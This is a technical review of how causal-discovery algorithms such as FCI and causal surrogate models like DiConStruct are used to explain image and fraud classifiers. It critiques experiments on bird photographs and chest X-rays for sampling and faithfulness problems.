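An analyst can reach a false conclusion if the data include a column for which radiologist wrote the report. Suppose one of two radiologists overlooks more fluid than the other, and patients go to them at random. The radiologist's identity is then associated with recorded fluid but not with the classifier's output, and the FCI result is that recorded fluid is not a cause of the output. This is correct for the entry in the report, since editing it would leave the X-ray unchanged. But an analyst who takes the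 node to mean fluid in the lung would wrongly conclude that draining the lung would not affect the output.

Selective records can also produce misleading graphs. Suppose fluid and nodules are unrelated, fluid appears in 30% of patients and nodules in 10%, and the classifier responds only to fluid. An archive keeps only the scans that show at least one of these findings. In the archive, 10% of patients with fluid have nodules, while all patients without fluid have them. FCI draws nodules o–o fluid o→ Ŷ, which makes nodules a possible cause of the output through fluid. FCI's full set of rules can account for selection, but its conclusions are then weaker. Sani and colleagues do not account for selection, though they drew their X-ray controls from images whose reports listed no findings.

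### How many cases are enough

An algorithm is pointwise consistent if, for each faithful distribution, its chance of returning a wrong graph falls to zero as the number of cases grows. It is uniformly consistent if, for any chosen error level, some sample size keeps that chance below the level for all faithful distributions at once. An analyst can say in advance that 10,000 cases are enough only if the algorithm is uniformly consistent.

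According to Uhler and colleagues, James Robins and colleagues showed in 2003 that PC and many other causal discovery algorithms are pointwise but not uniformly consistent, because a faithful distribution can be arbitrarily close to an unfaithful one. For the fraud detector, moving the split between countries ten times closer to even multiplies the number of payments required by 100, and the split can always be closer still.

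Zhang and Spirtes restored uniform consistency with a stronger assumption. A distribution of normal variables is λ-strong-faithful if, whenever two variables are not separated in the graph given a set S, their correlation given S is larger than λ in absolute value:

|corr(Xᵢ, Xⱼ | X_S)| > λ

In theory λ can shrink roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases. But the exceptions now occupy nonzero volume, so a random draw can land among them. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), a textbook, likewise cautions that although exact violations are special cases, many distributions lie close to one.

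Uhler and colleagues measured that volume by generating 10,000 random linear models for each setting, with coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. For ten variables with two neighbours each on average, nearly all models violated the assumption at λ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. If λ is 1/√n, those values of λ correspond to 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 cases.

These shares overstate the danger to any one conclusion. Ten variables give 45 pairs and 256 possible separating sets for each pair, and a single small correlation among these 11,520 counts as a violation. Most of these correlations don't involve the output. But the share fell only slightly when Uhler and colleagues counted just the correlations between neighbours that PC is likely to test. Excluding small coefficients lowered the share in sparse graphs but made little difference in dense ones, where influences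 can cancel along more routes.

One of the graphs that Uhler and colleagues analyse has the same shape as the data behind a classifier. One variable influences all the middle ones, and each of those influences the last, much as a true label influences features that influence the output. For p variables, the share of models that violate strong faithfulness is at least

1 − (1 − λ)^[(p − 2)(2^(p − 3) + 1)]

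With ten variables and λ = 0.01, this is more than 99.9%. For a tree, where only one path joins any two variables, the corresponding bound is 9%.

Almost all the violations counted in that formula come from tests that hold the last variable fixed, which for a classifier is Ŷ. Without those tests, the exponent shrinks to 2(p − 2) and the bound to 15%. The true share could be much higher, because the label's influences through different features can also cancel. Still, the drop in the bound is another reason to bar tests that hold Ŷ fixed.

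### Measured accuracy with hidden variables

Ramsey and colleagues compared FCI with five newer algorithms on simulated data. Most of the newer ones first score whole graphs by how well they fit the data, then use independence tests only to correct the result. GFCI, GRaSP-FCI and BOSS-FCI differ in how they search for the best-scoring graph. FCIT runs far fewer tests and checks each change for consistency. LV-Dumb runs no tests for hidden common causes and never draws a double-headed edge.

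The largest comparison with published figures for all six used 100 recorded variables, 10 hidden ones and 1,000 cases, repeated 20 times:

| Algorithm | Arrowheads that are correct | Directed edges from a true cause | Double-headed edges with a hidden common cause | Well-formed graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCI | 65% | 82% | 4% | 5% |
| GFCI | 79% | 88% | 6% | 20% |
| GRaSP-FCI | 89% | 97% | 10% | 25% |
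| BOSS-FCI | 90% | 98% | 10% | 10% |
| FCIT | 99% | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| LV-Dumb | 99% | 93% | None drawn | 100% |

About a third of FCI's arrowheads were wrong, and only one of its 20 graphs was well-formed, meaning that some set of causal graphs could have produced it. Ramsey and colleagues partly blame what they call the repeated testing problem. FCI removes an edge as soon as one test finds independence, so each additional test could remove a real edge. If each test detected a real dependence 95% of the time, and the tests were unrelated, a real edge would survive 20 tests only 36% of the time.

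The double-headed edges matter most for explaining a classifier, because Z ↔ Ŷ means that the feature Z is not a cause of the prediction Ŷ. Ramsey and colleagues found that at most a tenth of these edges were correct by their measure, and they advise treating such edges with caution in large models. Their measure is strict because it requires one hidden variable that directly influences both ends, while a correct double-headed edge can also stand for a longer chain. A low score therefore doesn't show that the feature was a cause. The arrowhead figures are a more direct test of that, and FCI did worst on those as well.

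An audit with a dozen features is an easier problem, and background knowledge supplies all the arrowheads at Ŷ. In simulations with 20 recorded variables, nearly every edge that any of the algorithms drew was real. FCI still had the least accurate arrowheads, but it came close to the others on directed edges. Other conditions in the benchmark made the task easier for all six algorithms. The effects were linear, the noise was normal, and Ramsey and colleagues added no measurement error.

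### Weaker assumptions, resampling and background knowledge

Defenders of these methods have several replies, one of which is to assume less. In 2021, Alexander Marx and colleagues proposed 2-adjacency faithfulness, which roughly allows an edge to be undetectable when an algorithm tests a pair of variables, provided the algorithm can detect it by also taking a third into account. This assumption holds for XOR but fails for the parity of three fair coins, where Ŷ is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, because holding any one coin fixed still leaves each of the other two unrelated to the output. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* extends the idea to larger groups of variables, but larger groups again require enormous samples.

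Uhler and colleagues describe another weakened assumption, k-triangle-faithfulness, as less restrictive than strong faithfulness, but note that methods using it sometimes return "undecidable". That seems a good trade for an audit, since an undecided result does less harm than wrongly ruling out a cause.

Running fewer tests also helps. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2024) responds to concerns about faithfulness by arguing that skipping unnecessary tests leaves fewer chances to mistake a weak dependence for independence. The results for FCIT also suggest that running fewer tests helps.

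Sani and colleagues rely on resampling, drawing many new datasets from the original one, running FCI on each, and counting how often an edge appears. This exposes conclusions that depend on a few unusual cases, such as the four misread patients, but it cannot reveal an error present in the whole population. The false edge from heart failure to the output would appear in nearly every resample of a large record, so it would look trustworthy.

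The remaining reply is to use background knowledge. Sani and colleagues point out that causal discovery has always needed it, because stronger conclusions require stronger assumptions. Zhang and Spirtes similarly suggest, on theoretical grounds, that uniform consistency needs something close to strong faithfulness unless the analyst already knows a good deal about the causes. Uhler and colleagues show that in the three-variable example, if the analyst knows the order of the variables and no common causes are missing, each arrow depends on a single coefficient, and cancellation no longer matters. With human-readable features, the analyst usually knows that the output comes last but can't be sure that no common cause is missing.

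## Tests on bird photographs and chest X-rays

Sani and colleagues also tested their method on two neural networks that classify real images. One sorts photographs of birds into groups, and the other screens chest X-rays for pneumonia. The learned graphs are much harder to check here than for the classifier they built for the shapes, because nobody knows what these two networks respond to.

### The bird classifier

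The photographs come from a public collection of 11,788 images in 200 categories, mostly single species. Many categories have few images, so Sani and colleagues merged them into nine groups: flycatchers, gulls, kingfishers, sparrows, terns, vireos, warblers, woodpeckers and wrens. They discarded birds that fit none of these, which left 5,514 images, and then thinned out the largest groups, which left 3,538. The classifier, a ResNet18 network, names the right group for 86.57% of 529 test images, whereas guessing would be right about 11% of the time. (The paper gives 2,849 training and 520 validation images, and with the test images these add up to 3,898. A training set of 2,489 would give the correct total, so two digits have probably changed places.)

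Each photograph has annotations for 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the back is striped. With so many attributes, some combinations of values occur too rarely to give the independence tests enough cases. Sani and colleagues therefore merged the 312 into 26: sixteen colours, five patterns, the shapes of the bill, wings and tail, the length of the bill, and the size of the bird. Back pattern, for instance, became one attribute with the values solid, spotted, striped, multi-coloured and missing.

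The merging limits what the graph can show about colour. The main text groups red, yellow and orange as warm colours, but the codes in the appendix group blue with red and yellow, and orange with green and purple. Under the appendix's coding, blue and yellow wings have the same value. If the network used wing colour to tell blue kingfishers from yellow warblers, the data given to FCI would show no difference in wing colour between them.

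A "missing" value can also reflect the photograph rather than the bird. An annotator might leave out wing shape because the photograph doesn't show the wings well. If wings are easier to describe in flight, and gulls appear in flight more often than wrens, then "wing shape" partly records whether the bird was flying. The graph could then have an edge from wing shape to the output because the network responds to open sky.

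Sani and colleagues ran FCI with a chi-square test, a threshold of 0.05 and at most four variables held fixed at once. This limit greatly reduces computation because, with 26 attributes and the output, each pair of variables has 15,276 possible separating sets of up to four variables, compared with about 33.5 million of any size. However, FCI keeps an edge between two variables if only a larger set would make them independent.

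Twenty-two of the 26 attributes have five values, so holding even four of them fixed divides the 3,538 photographs into 625 groups, with fewer than six in each on average. Within those groups, the test compares up to five values of an attribute across nine possible outputs. With so few photographs, it will often miss a real dependence.

### The X-ray classifier

The X-rays come from ChestX-ray8, a public collection of 108,948 images from 32,217 patients, with radiologists' reports. Sani and colleagues took the 120 images that a radiologist had marked as showing pneumonia. They drew 120 controls at random from the images whose reports listed no findings, and later dropped one control because of missing information.

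The interpretable features are seven findings, which software had extracted from the text of the reports:

- Atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung.
- Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart.
- Effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall.
- Infiltration is a hazy or dense area where fluid or cells have filled the lung tissue.
- A mass is a large solid spot on the lung.
- A nodule is a small one.
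- Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall.

A second ResNet18, trained to separate the pneumonia images from the controls, classified 41 of 55 test images correctly (74.55%). With so few test images, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 84%. Another draft gives 50 test images, but an accuracy of 74.55% is impossible with 50 images. Sani and colleagues ran FCI with a threshold of 0.01 and no limit on how many findings a test could hold fixed.

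### Edge stability

Sani and colleagues resampled their data with the bootstrap, which draws cases at random with replacement, so that some cases appear several times and others not at all. They made 50 such resamples of the bird data and 100 of the X-ray data, and ran FCI on each. The stability of a feature Z is

stability(Z) = (resamples with Z → Ŷ or Z o→ Ŷ) / (all resamples)

In the January 2025 text, the most stable features for the bird classifier are wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. Wing colour and tail pattern do not appear to matter. For the X-ray classifier, the most stable findings are atelectasis, infiltration and effusion, whereas a mass or a nodule does not come out as important.

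The formula counts definite and possible causes alike, although they mean very different things. In the simulation with shapes, an analyst who had not recorded circles would find the triangle to be a possible cause (T o→ Ŷ). With 20,000 images, nearly every resample would give the same edge, so the triangle's stability would be close to 100% even though it has no effect on the output. Reporting the two kinds of edge separately would show how often FCI had ruled out a hidden common cause as the whole explanation.

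Low stability is also hard to interpret, because the measure counts a feature only when it has its own edge to the output. In the invented clinic, heart failure affected the output only through fluid, so its stability would be near zero despite its large effect.

Resampling also raises the tests' false positive rates above their thresholds. Each resample keeps the chance associations in the original data and adds new ones. For two unrelated yes-or-no variables, this roughly doubles the expected chi-square statistic. A test will then find a dependence in about 17% of resamples at a threshold of 0.05, and in about 7% at a threshold of 0.01, averaged over many original datasets.

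The bird results also vary between drafts of the paper. Another draft uses thresholds of 0.00001 for the birds and 0.05 for the X-rays. In it, size, eye colour and bill shape are the most stable causes of the bird classifier's output, although the caption of one graph still lists wing shape and wing pattern. Both drafts report 86.57% accuracy, so the classifier was probably the same and only the analysis had changed. If the threshold accounts for the different ranking, an auditor's conclusion about this network depends on a setting that isn't part of the network. The top three findings for the X-rays are the same in both drafts.

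### Controls without findings

The X-ray data have a more serious problem. Sani and colleagues chose only control images with the value zero for all seven findings, so any image with a finding must be a pneumonia image. In a hospital, some patients without pneumonia have an effusion caused by heart failure, or a partly collapsed lung after surgery, but this dataset contains no such patients.

This produces associations even if the classifier ignores every finding. Suppose it flags 75% of the pneumonia images and 25% of the controls, regardless of what else the images show, and suppose there are 120 images in each group. The association between a finding and the output then depends only on how common the finding is among the pneumonia images:

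| Pneumonia images with the finding | Flagged, with the finding | Flagged, without the finding | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 75% | 44% | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 75% | 46% | 0.001 |
| 10% | 75% | 49% | 0.08 |
| 5% | 75% | 49% | 0.2 |

None of these findings has any effect on the output. With a threshold of 0.01, a test would usually detect an association for the two common findings but not for the two rare ones. So the ranking of findings by stability may partly reflect how common they are in patients with pneumonia. The frequency of each finding among the 120 pneumonia images would show how far this explains the result.

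Holding other findings fixed doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of controls also links the findings to one another. For example, if two findings are unrelated among pneumonia patients and each is present in 30% of them, then in the combined data the second finding appears in 30% of the images with the first but only 12% of the images without it. With enough images, FCI would keep an edge between every pair of findings, and between every finding and the output.

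As in the shapes example without the circle, every feature would then get the edge Z o→ Ŷ. All seven would count as possible causes with 100% stability, even though the classifier ignores them. With only 239 images, some of these edges would disappear because the tests couldn't detect the weaker associations.

Sani and colleagues mention that PAGs can represent selection bias, but treat this as irrelevant to their purposes. That is reasonable for the bird data, because they thinned out the photographs by true group, and the true label has no causes in their assumed graph. Such sampling changes how common each group is, but not how the attributes and the output are related within a group. Taking equal numbers of X-rays with and without pneumonia would be harmless for the same reason, but also requiring the controls to have no findings is harmful.

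An image could enter the X-ray data if it showed pneumonia or if its report listed no findings, so each of the seven findings influences whether an image is included. Under selection, a tail at a finding means that the finding influences either the output or inclusion. This is true of every finding whatever the classifier does, so even a directed edge Z → Ŷ would not establish that a finding affects the output. An arrowhead at a finding means that it influences neither, which is false for all seven. Sani and colleagues report double-headed edges in one of their X-ray graphs. Each of these edges has an arrowhead at one or more findings, so it must be a mistake under the correct interpretation.

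Drawing the controls from all patients without pneumonia, including those with other findings, would remove the problem. With the existing images, an analyst could run FCI on the pneumonia images alone, where the findings vary but the true label doesn't. The 119 controls would add nothing, since no finding varies among them, but the remaining 120 images are probably too few to learn much about seven findings.

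Another option is to keep all the images and add the true label as a variable, so that FCI can test whether a finding and the output are independent once the label is known. But every finding would then imply the label "pneumonia", which is the kind of deterministic relation that causes FCI to make errors.

### Plausible results from an unknown classifier

Sani and colleagues call it reassuring that atelectasis, infiltration and effusion are clinically relevant in patients with pneumonia. But clinical relevance concerns the true label, Y, while the graph is supposed to explain the classifier's output, Ŷ. The output of any classifier that does better than guessing is associated with pneumonia, and therefore with its signs, such as infiltration, which is close to what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

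In the earlier example of a network that responds only to the marker printed by a portable scanner, the output would still be associated with infiltration if doctors used that scanner mostly for patients with pneumonia. Nobody recorded the scanner, so FCI could easily return infiltration o→ Ŷ. The result would look as sensible to a doctor as it does now, and the auditor would approve a classifier that had learned to detect the marker instead of signs of disease.

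Plausibility is weak evidence for the bird explanations too. The draft that lists size, eye colour and bill shape describes them as "intuitively salient" for telling birds apart. A birdwatcher could say the same of wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. Nearly any of the 26 attributes would seem salient, because people chose them to describe birds.

Adding each bird's true group to the data would be useful. Otherwise, the group is a hidden common cause of all the attributes, and it can also affect the output through anything the attributes leave out, such as water behind a gull. If FCI could hold the group fixed, it could test whether wing shape affects the output among terns.

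Even then, most of the evidence would come from the classifier's mistakes, because the output is the same for all correctly classified birds in a group. An error rate of 13% is about 475 of the 3,538 photographs. The real number is probably smaller, because Sani and colleagues describe resampling the whole dataset, including the training images, on which networks usually make fewer mistakes. Including training images matters for the X-rays too, because if a network has memorised the right answers for them, analysing its output on them is nearly the same as analysing the true label.

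Stability cannot make up for the lack of a known answer, because associations created by the choice of controls or due to the missing true group are present in every resample. The experiments do show that the method can be run on real annotated images and gives specific answers, with some edges recurring across many resamples. That is a reason to investigate wing shape or effusion further, for example by editing the images, but it is weak evidence that the networks respond to either.

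Sani and colleagues name the lack of a known answer as a limitation. Besides experiments on edited images, they suggest asking users whether such explanations help them understand a system, and working with doctors to learn what information doctors need. Such surveys would measure whether a graph is useful to people, but a false graph could also score well.

### The comparison with LIME and SHAP

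Sani and colleagues also applied LIME and SHAP to the same networks. LIME divides an image into patches, hides different combinations of them and records how the classifier's output changes. It then fits a simple model to the results and highlights the patches that count for or against the predicted class.

The tests used Deep Explainer, a version of SHAP that compares an image with a set of reference images and divides the difference in the network's output among the pixels. It does this by working backwards through the network's layers.

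Sani and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP with default settings and show the results for a few representative images. Both methods highlighted parts of the bird or large areas of the lungs. The researchers object that a user can't tell from a highlighted wing whether its shape, its pattern or something else affected the classification. An effusion and a pneumothorax can occupy the same part of the chest, so a highlighted region doesn't distinguish between them. They also point out that each map covers only one image, which makes it hard to generalise about the network. They conclude that LIME and SHAP are largely uninformative for their purposes.

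These objections describe the maps fairly, but the methods being compared had different inputs. FCI received a table of human annotations with separate columns for wing shape and wing pattern, while LIME and SHAP received pixels. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that FCI can tell overlapping features apart because of the features they gave it. Any method that used the same table could do so.

A fairer comparison would give SHAP the annotations as well. An analyst could train a simple model to predict the network's output from the 26 attributes, then calculate SHAP values for that model. Wing shape and wing pattern would get separate scores, and averaging these over all photographs would give a global ranking. To show an advantage, FCI would have to identify as a non-cause some feature that ranks high by association, as the triangle does. The real-data results include no such feature, and even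 if they did, nobody could tell which method was right, because the true causes aren't known.

The methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they need. In the published abstract, Sani and colleagues describe an analyst who can query the classifier but cannot look inside it. LIME works under those conditions, while Deep Explainer needs access to the network. FCI needs only the classifier's recorded outputs, but someone also has to annotate every case.

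Pixel maps can reveal features that nobody thought to annotate, an advantage the comparison leaves out. If the X-ray network responded to a marker in the corner of the image, a map might highlight that corner, and an auditor could then find the marker. FCI could at best draw a double-headed edge, which doesn't identify the hidden cause.

Collecting annotations is expensive, so Sani and colleagues looked for ways to extract interpretable features automatically. They considered a method by Krzysztof Chalupka, Pietro Perona and Frederick Eberhardt that learns to change an image's class with as small an edit as possible. Applied to a classifier's output, the method would only find the smallest set of pixel changes that alters that output. It also wouldn't name what it had changed in a photograph of an oriole, so an analyst couldn't use the edited photograph to annotate other birds.

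The alternatives had similar drawbacks. One uses an object-detection network, but someone must first supply the categories, such as bicycles and aeroplanes. Others compress medical images into a short list of numbers that may not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. Sani and colleagues conclude that features tend to be less interpretable when they are found more automatically. They suggest that having people choose the features may even be desirable when checking a classifier for bias.

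## Causal surrogates that assume no hidden common causes

A partial ancestral graph gives no effect sizes, and it often identifies a feature as only a possible cause of the output. An analyst can get much more by assuming causal sufficiency, which means that no hidden variable influences two of the recorded ones. Ordinary arrows then replace the circles and double-headed edges, and each variable gets an equation. The equations give effect sizes and counterfactuals for single cases, such as the label a patient would have received if there had been no fluid in the lung.

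However, hidden common causes now produce false arrows, and each false arrow also gets an effect size. For the invented clinic, for example, PC would return an arrow from nodules to the output.

### How DiConStruct works

Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) accept this limitation in *DiConStruct* to explain individual outputs. DiConStruct is a surrogate, a second and more readable model trained to imitate the classifier. It explains the classifier's score s, a number between 0 and 1, without changing the classifier. The surrogate takes the same inputs as the classifier, estimates a set of interpretable features, which Moreira and colleagues call concepts, and then estimates the score from the concepts.

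The surrogate needs a causal graph before training starts. Experts can draw one, or an algorithm can learn one from the concept labels and the scores. Moreira and colleagues used three algorithms:

- PC, which relies on independence tests.
- ICA-LiNGAM, which assumes linear effects and noise that doesn't follow a normal distribution, and uses the shape of the noise to direct the arrows. Yes-or-no concepts fit these assumptions poorly.
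- NOTEARS, which searches for the best-fitting weights under a penalty that rules out cycles.

The score was not allowed to have children in the graph, since it causes no concept. None of the three algorithms can output an edge that represents a hidden common cause.

A neural network then computes one number u_k for each concept from the inputs. These numbers are the exogenous variables, and they stand for whatever the other concepts don't explain. They should be independent of one another, because a dependence would point to a hidden common cause of two concepts. To encourage independence, Moreira and colleagues shuffle each u_k separately across cases, which destroys any dependence, and train a second network to tell real combinations from shuffled ones. If D(u) is that network's probability that a combination is real, the penalty is

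L_E = E[ log( D(u) / (1 − D(u)) ) ]

This is close to zero when the second network can only guess.

The concept estimates follow the arrows of the graph. With logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the inverse of the expit function, the equations are:

- ẑ_k = expit( b_k + logit(u_k) + Σ w_jk logit(ẑ_j) )
- ŝ = expit( b_s + Σ w_js logit(ẑ_j) )

Each sum runs over the direct causes j in the graph, and the surrogate learns the weights w and the constants b. It learns everything together by minimising

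L = L_D + βL_C + γL_E

L_D measures how far ŝ is from the classifier's score, L_C measures how far the concept estimates are from their labels, and β and γ set the balance.

To explain one case, the surrogate keeps that case's u values, sets a concept to "present" or "absent", and recomputes the score. The change in the score is the concept's attribution. "Absent" means the 5th percentile of the concept's training values rather than 0, because logit(0) is infinite, and "present" means the 95th percentile.

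Suppose the graph is heart failure → fluid → score, with weights of 1, constants of 0 and u = 0.5 for fluid. A patient with a heart failure estimate of 0.9 gets 0.9 for fluid and 0.9 for the score. Lowering heart failure to 0.1 lowers both to 0.1, so the attribution is −0.8. Moreira and colleagues describe their attributions as total effects, which this calculation gives. But they also instruct readers to leave the remaining concept predictions fixed. Fluid would then stay at 0.9 and heart failure would get an attribution of zero. Anyone repeating the method has to decide which effect to compute.

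These equations use the same weights for every case. In a "local" version, a network computes new weights for each case from the u values and the classifier's score, so the surrogate receives the number it is supposed to imitate. With a single concept and no constant, the weight logit(s)/logit(ẑ) reproduces the score exactly, whatever the concept is. Suppose a classifier doesn't use fever, and a feverish patient has a score of 0.9 and a fever estimate of 0.9. The weight is 1, and the surrogate matches the score. With that weight, lowering fever to 0.1 lowers ŝ to 0.1, so fever gets an attribution of −0.8 despite having no effect on the classifier. The trained surrogates may not behave this way, but measuring how well they imitate the classifier can't show whether they do.

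### Learned graphs against a trivial one

Moreira and colleagues tested DiConStruct on the same public bird photographs that Sani and colleagues used and on a private dataset of about 5.5 million online purchases, of which 2% were fraudulent. The bird classifier separates warblers from all other birds. For fraud detection, they explained two classifiers, a neural network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

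The most useful comparison is with a trivial graph, in which every concept has an arrow to the score and no concept influences another. If the learned graphs captured something real about the causes, surrogates built on them should do better. Moreira and colleagues measure fidelity as 1 minus the average absolute difference between ŝ and s. For the version with fixed weights and no independence penalty, fidelity on test data was:

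| Graph | Birds | Fraud, neural network | Fraud, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 92.8% ± 0.5 | 96.1% ± 0.2 | 92.5% ± 1.3 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 93.9% ± 0.6 | 96.4% ± 0.4 | 92.0% ± 1.5 |
| NOTEARS | 94.3% ± 0.8 | 96.6% ± 0.3 | 92.2% ± 0.7 |
| Trivial | 93.8% ± 0.4 | 96.4% ± 0.3 | 92.2% ± 1.2 |

The best learned graph beats the trivial one by about half a percentage point or less, and PC does worse than the trivial graph on the birds. The ± figures measure how much the results vary with the training settings, and they are mostly larger than the gains. With the independence penalty, the largest gain is 1.3 points, for LightGBM, where the trivial graph's results vary by 2.2. The trivial graph also gives the most accurate bird concepts in all four versions of the method, though by small margins.

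Only 12.6% of the birds are warblers, so if the classifier's average score is about the same, a surrogate that always returned 0 would already have a fidelity of about 87%. The local version of DiConStruct reaches nearly 99% on the birds, compared with 96.3% for an ordinary network trained only to imitate the score. Moreira and colleagues attribute the local version's higher fidelity to its use of the score as an input. With fixed weights, DiConStruct does about as well as a concept bottleneck model that is trained to imitate the classifier but has no causal graph.

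Even if the learned graphs had achieved clearly higher fidelity, that would not have shown that their arrows were right. In the heart failure example, a trivial graph could imitate the score equally well by using fluid and giving heart failure a weight of zero, which would make the attribution to heart failure 0 instead of −0.8. Fidelity cannot distinguish the two graphs because it measures how well a surrogate predicts recorded cases, and the graphs differ in what they predict under an intervention.

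Causal sufficiency is also doubtful in both datasets. For the birds, Moreira and colleagues kept the seven of 28 concepts most strongly associated with the score. Being a warbler affects all seven, and can also affect the score through the 21 they dropped. For fraud, analysts labelled six concepts, such as "suspicious device" and "good customer history", on 2,643 purchases. Models trained on 1,934 of these then supplied the concept labels for training the surrogates. Those models calculate the labels largely from the purchase's recorded details, which also determine the score, so the details are a common cause of both. Khademi and Honavar had the same problem when they compressed digits into ten numbers.

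The fraud surrogates also learned only from the roughly 460,000 purchases for which the fraud system's predictions were least certain. Selecting cases by the system's score can create an association between concepts that are unrelated among purchases in general, as selecting flagged patients did between pneumonia and heart failure.

In the example explanation for one purchase, a suspicious device contributes most to the score, and the lack of a good customer history makes the other suspicious concepts more likely. A simpler account is that a fraudster caused both the missing history and the suspicious device, but the graph has no node for the fraudster.

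### Concept completeness

Moreira and colleagues require a valid explanation to have independent exogenous variables and complete concepts. A set of concepts is complete if it alone is enough to predict the classifier's output. The completeness score, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2020, compares the best prediction from the concepts with the best prediction from the full input. A classifier predicts its own output perfectly from the full input, so a surrogate's score is the accuracy of the best prediction from the concepts.

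Concepts can nearly satisfy both requirements without having any effect on the output. Suppose the classifier again responds only to the marker on portable scans, and flags 400 of 1,000 patients. This time, the heart's outline looks enlarged if the patient has heart failure or if the scan is portable. Heart failure affects 200 patients and is unrelated to the choice of machine. The analyst records heart failure and the outline, but not the machine:

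| Patients | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure, enlarged outline | 200 | 80 |
| No heart failure, enlarged outline | 320 | 320 |
| No heart failure, normal outline | 480 | 0 |

The classifier flags 40% of patients with heart failure and 40% of those without, so FCI removes the edge between heart failure and the output. The outline is associated with both, so it is a collider, and FCI returns

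heart failure o→ outline ↔ Ŷ

The double-headed edge correctly rules out the outline as a cause and indicates that something is missing from the record.

A method that assumes causal sufficiency has no such edge. Because the output can't have children, its graph becomes

heart failure → outline → Ŷ

The equation for the output then gives patients with an enlarged outline a 77% chance of being flagged (400 of 520) and other patients no chance. It implies that shrinking every outline would remove all 400 flags, but doing so would remove none. It also implies that the classifier would flag 77% of patients if everyone had heart failure and 31% if nobody did. The correct figure is 40% in both cases.

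Neither requirement reveals the mistake. The outline's exogenous variable absorbs the effect of the machine, which is independent of heart failure. DiConStruct gives the score no exogenous variable, so its independence penalty can detect a hidden cause shared by two concepts but not one shared by a concept and the score. Completeness is also high, because an analyst can use the two concepts to predict the verdict correctly for 920 patients (92%), although neither concept affects it.

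The figure is 88% from the outline alone. Adding a false arrow from heart failure to the output would therefore improve the fit. This matters because Moreira and colleagues advise experts to consider adding more direct causes of the score when their graph is poor at both imitating the classifier and predicting the concepts.

They acknowledge that completeness is a strong assumption and that causal discovery can't make up for missing concepts, and they suggest adding unnamed concepts to cover whatever the named ones omit. Two later methods build in completeness. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) explains how a language model classifies texts, using a graph in which the text affects the prediction only through concepts that the same model extracts. The graph may contain cycles, but the prediction has only incoming edges. Shah (2026), in *Causal Concept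 Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, trains explanations so that the relevant concepts fully reconstruct the output and their separate effects add up to the total. Effects can't add up this way for every classifier. With the fraud detector that flags a mismatch between two countries, changing either country alone reverses the verdict, but changing both doesn't.

### Running the classifier on generated images

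A surrogate can be wrong about the classifier as well as about the features. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, avoid the first kind of error by running the actual classifier. They model only the concepts and the way concepts produce an image. The causal graph of the concepts is an input to the method, and it allows no hidden common causes. A generator α turns the concepts z and a remainder w, which covers everything else in the image, into the image itself:

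x = α(z, w)

They assume that z and w are independent. To find out whether changing a concept would change the verdict on one image, the method takes these steps:

1. Identify the image's concepts z and its remainder w.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value, and leave everything that it doesn't influence unchanged.
3. Use the equations to find the probability of each combination of values for the concepts that it does influence.
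4. Generate an image for each combination, with the same w, and run the classifier on it.
5. Add up the probabilities of the combinations that receive the new verdict.

The total is the probability of sufficiency, the chance that the change would have been enough to produce the other verdict.

Bjøru and colleagues demonstrated this with CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. One classifier predicts whether a person is young. It classifies one woman as young, and would still do so if the image showed her as an older person, unless it also showed grey hair or glasses. The probability that ageing would change the prediction is therefore the probability that it would give her grey hair or glasses, which is 0.121 under their model. Treating the concepts as unrelated gives 0, because ageing would then not affect her hair or glasses.

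Even with no hidden common causes, the graph and the data don't determine this number. The data show how common grey hair is among young and old women, but not which women would turn grey. A person's hair could depend on two yes-or-no causes, age and gender, in 16 ways, and many mixtures of these fit the same data. Bjøru and colleagues chose a mixture by excluding implausible patterns, such as hair that is grey only in youth. Across all mixtures that fit, the answer for this woman lies between 0.121 and 0.138. This range is narrow, but the researchers warn that for unusual cases it can run from 0 to 1, so two models that fit the data equally well could give opposite explanations.

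Among people whom the classifier labels young and who don't have grey hair, adding grey hair would change the label for 32% (58% of men and 18% of women). Adding glasses would change it for 0.2%. The grey hair result is a good reason to examine the classifier, but the generator may account for part of it. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that the images with grey hair are of poorer quality and that the generator can slightly alter a person's apparent age even when age is meant to stay fixed.

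A missing concept can also cause problems in the generator. If wrinkles are not among the concepts, the generator may learn to add them when it adds grey hair, because the two go together in photographs. The explanation would then attribute the effect of the wrinkles to grey hair. Bjøru and colleagues describe this risk in general terms and recommend an extensive vocabulary of concepts. In their demonstration, w is the whole original image, which violates the assumption that w is independent of the concepts, and they checked by eye that the generator separated them.

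Building the graph also required judgement. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to orient many of the arrows, and they removed an association between age and gender as an artefact of how the data were collected. They kept an arrow from gender to smiling, but acknowledged that the selection of photographs might explain the link instead. FCI could use a circle to leave such a question open, but calculating a counterfactual requires choosing one explanation.

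### Factors that are independent by design

Hidden common causes disappear altogether if the analyst gives up named features. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, train a generator that builds images from a few random numbers, called latent factors. The factors are independent and nothing in the model influences them, so they can't share a cause with the output. One group, α, should influence the classifier, while the other, β, covers the remaining variation. Training maximises

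I(α; Ŷ) + λ · D

D measures how closely the generated images resemble real ones, and λ sets its weight. I(α; Ŷ) is the mutual information, or how much knowing α reduces uncertainty about the output. Normally this measures association. Here it also measures causal influence, because α has no causes and is independent of β, so that observing a value of α and setting it have the same consequences:

P(Ŷ | do(α)) = P(Ŷ | α)

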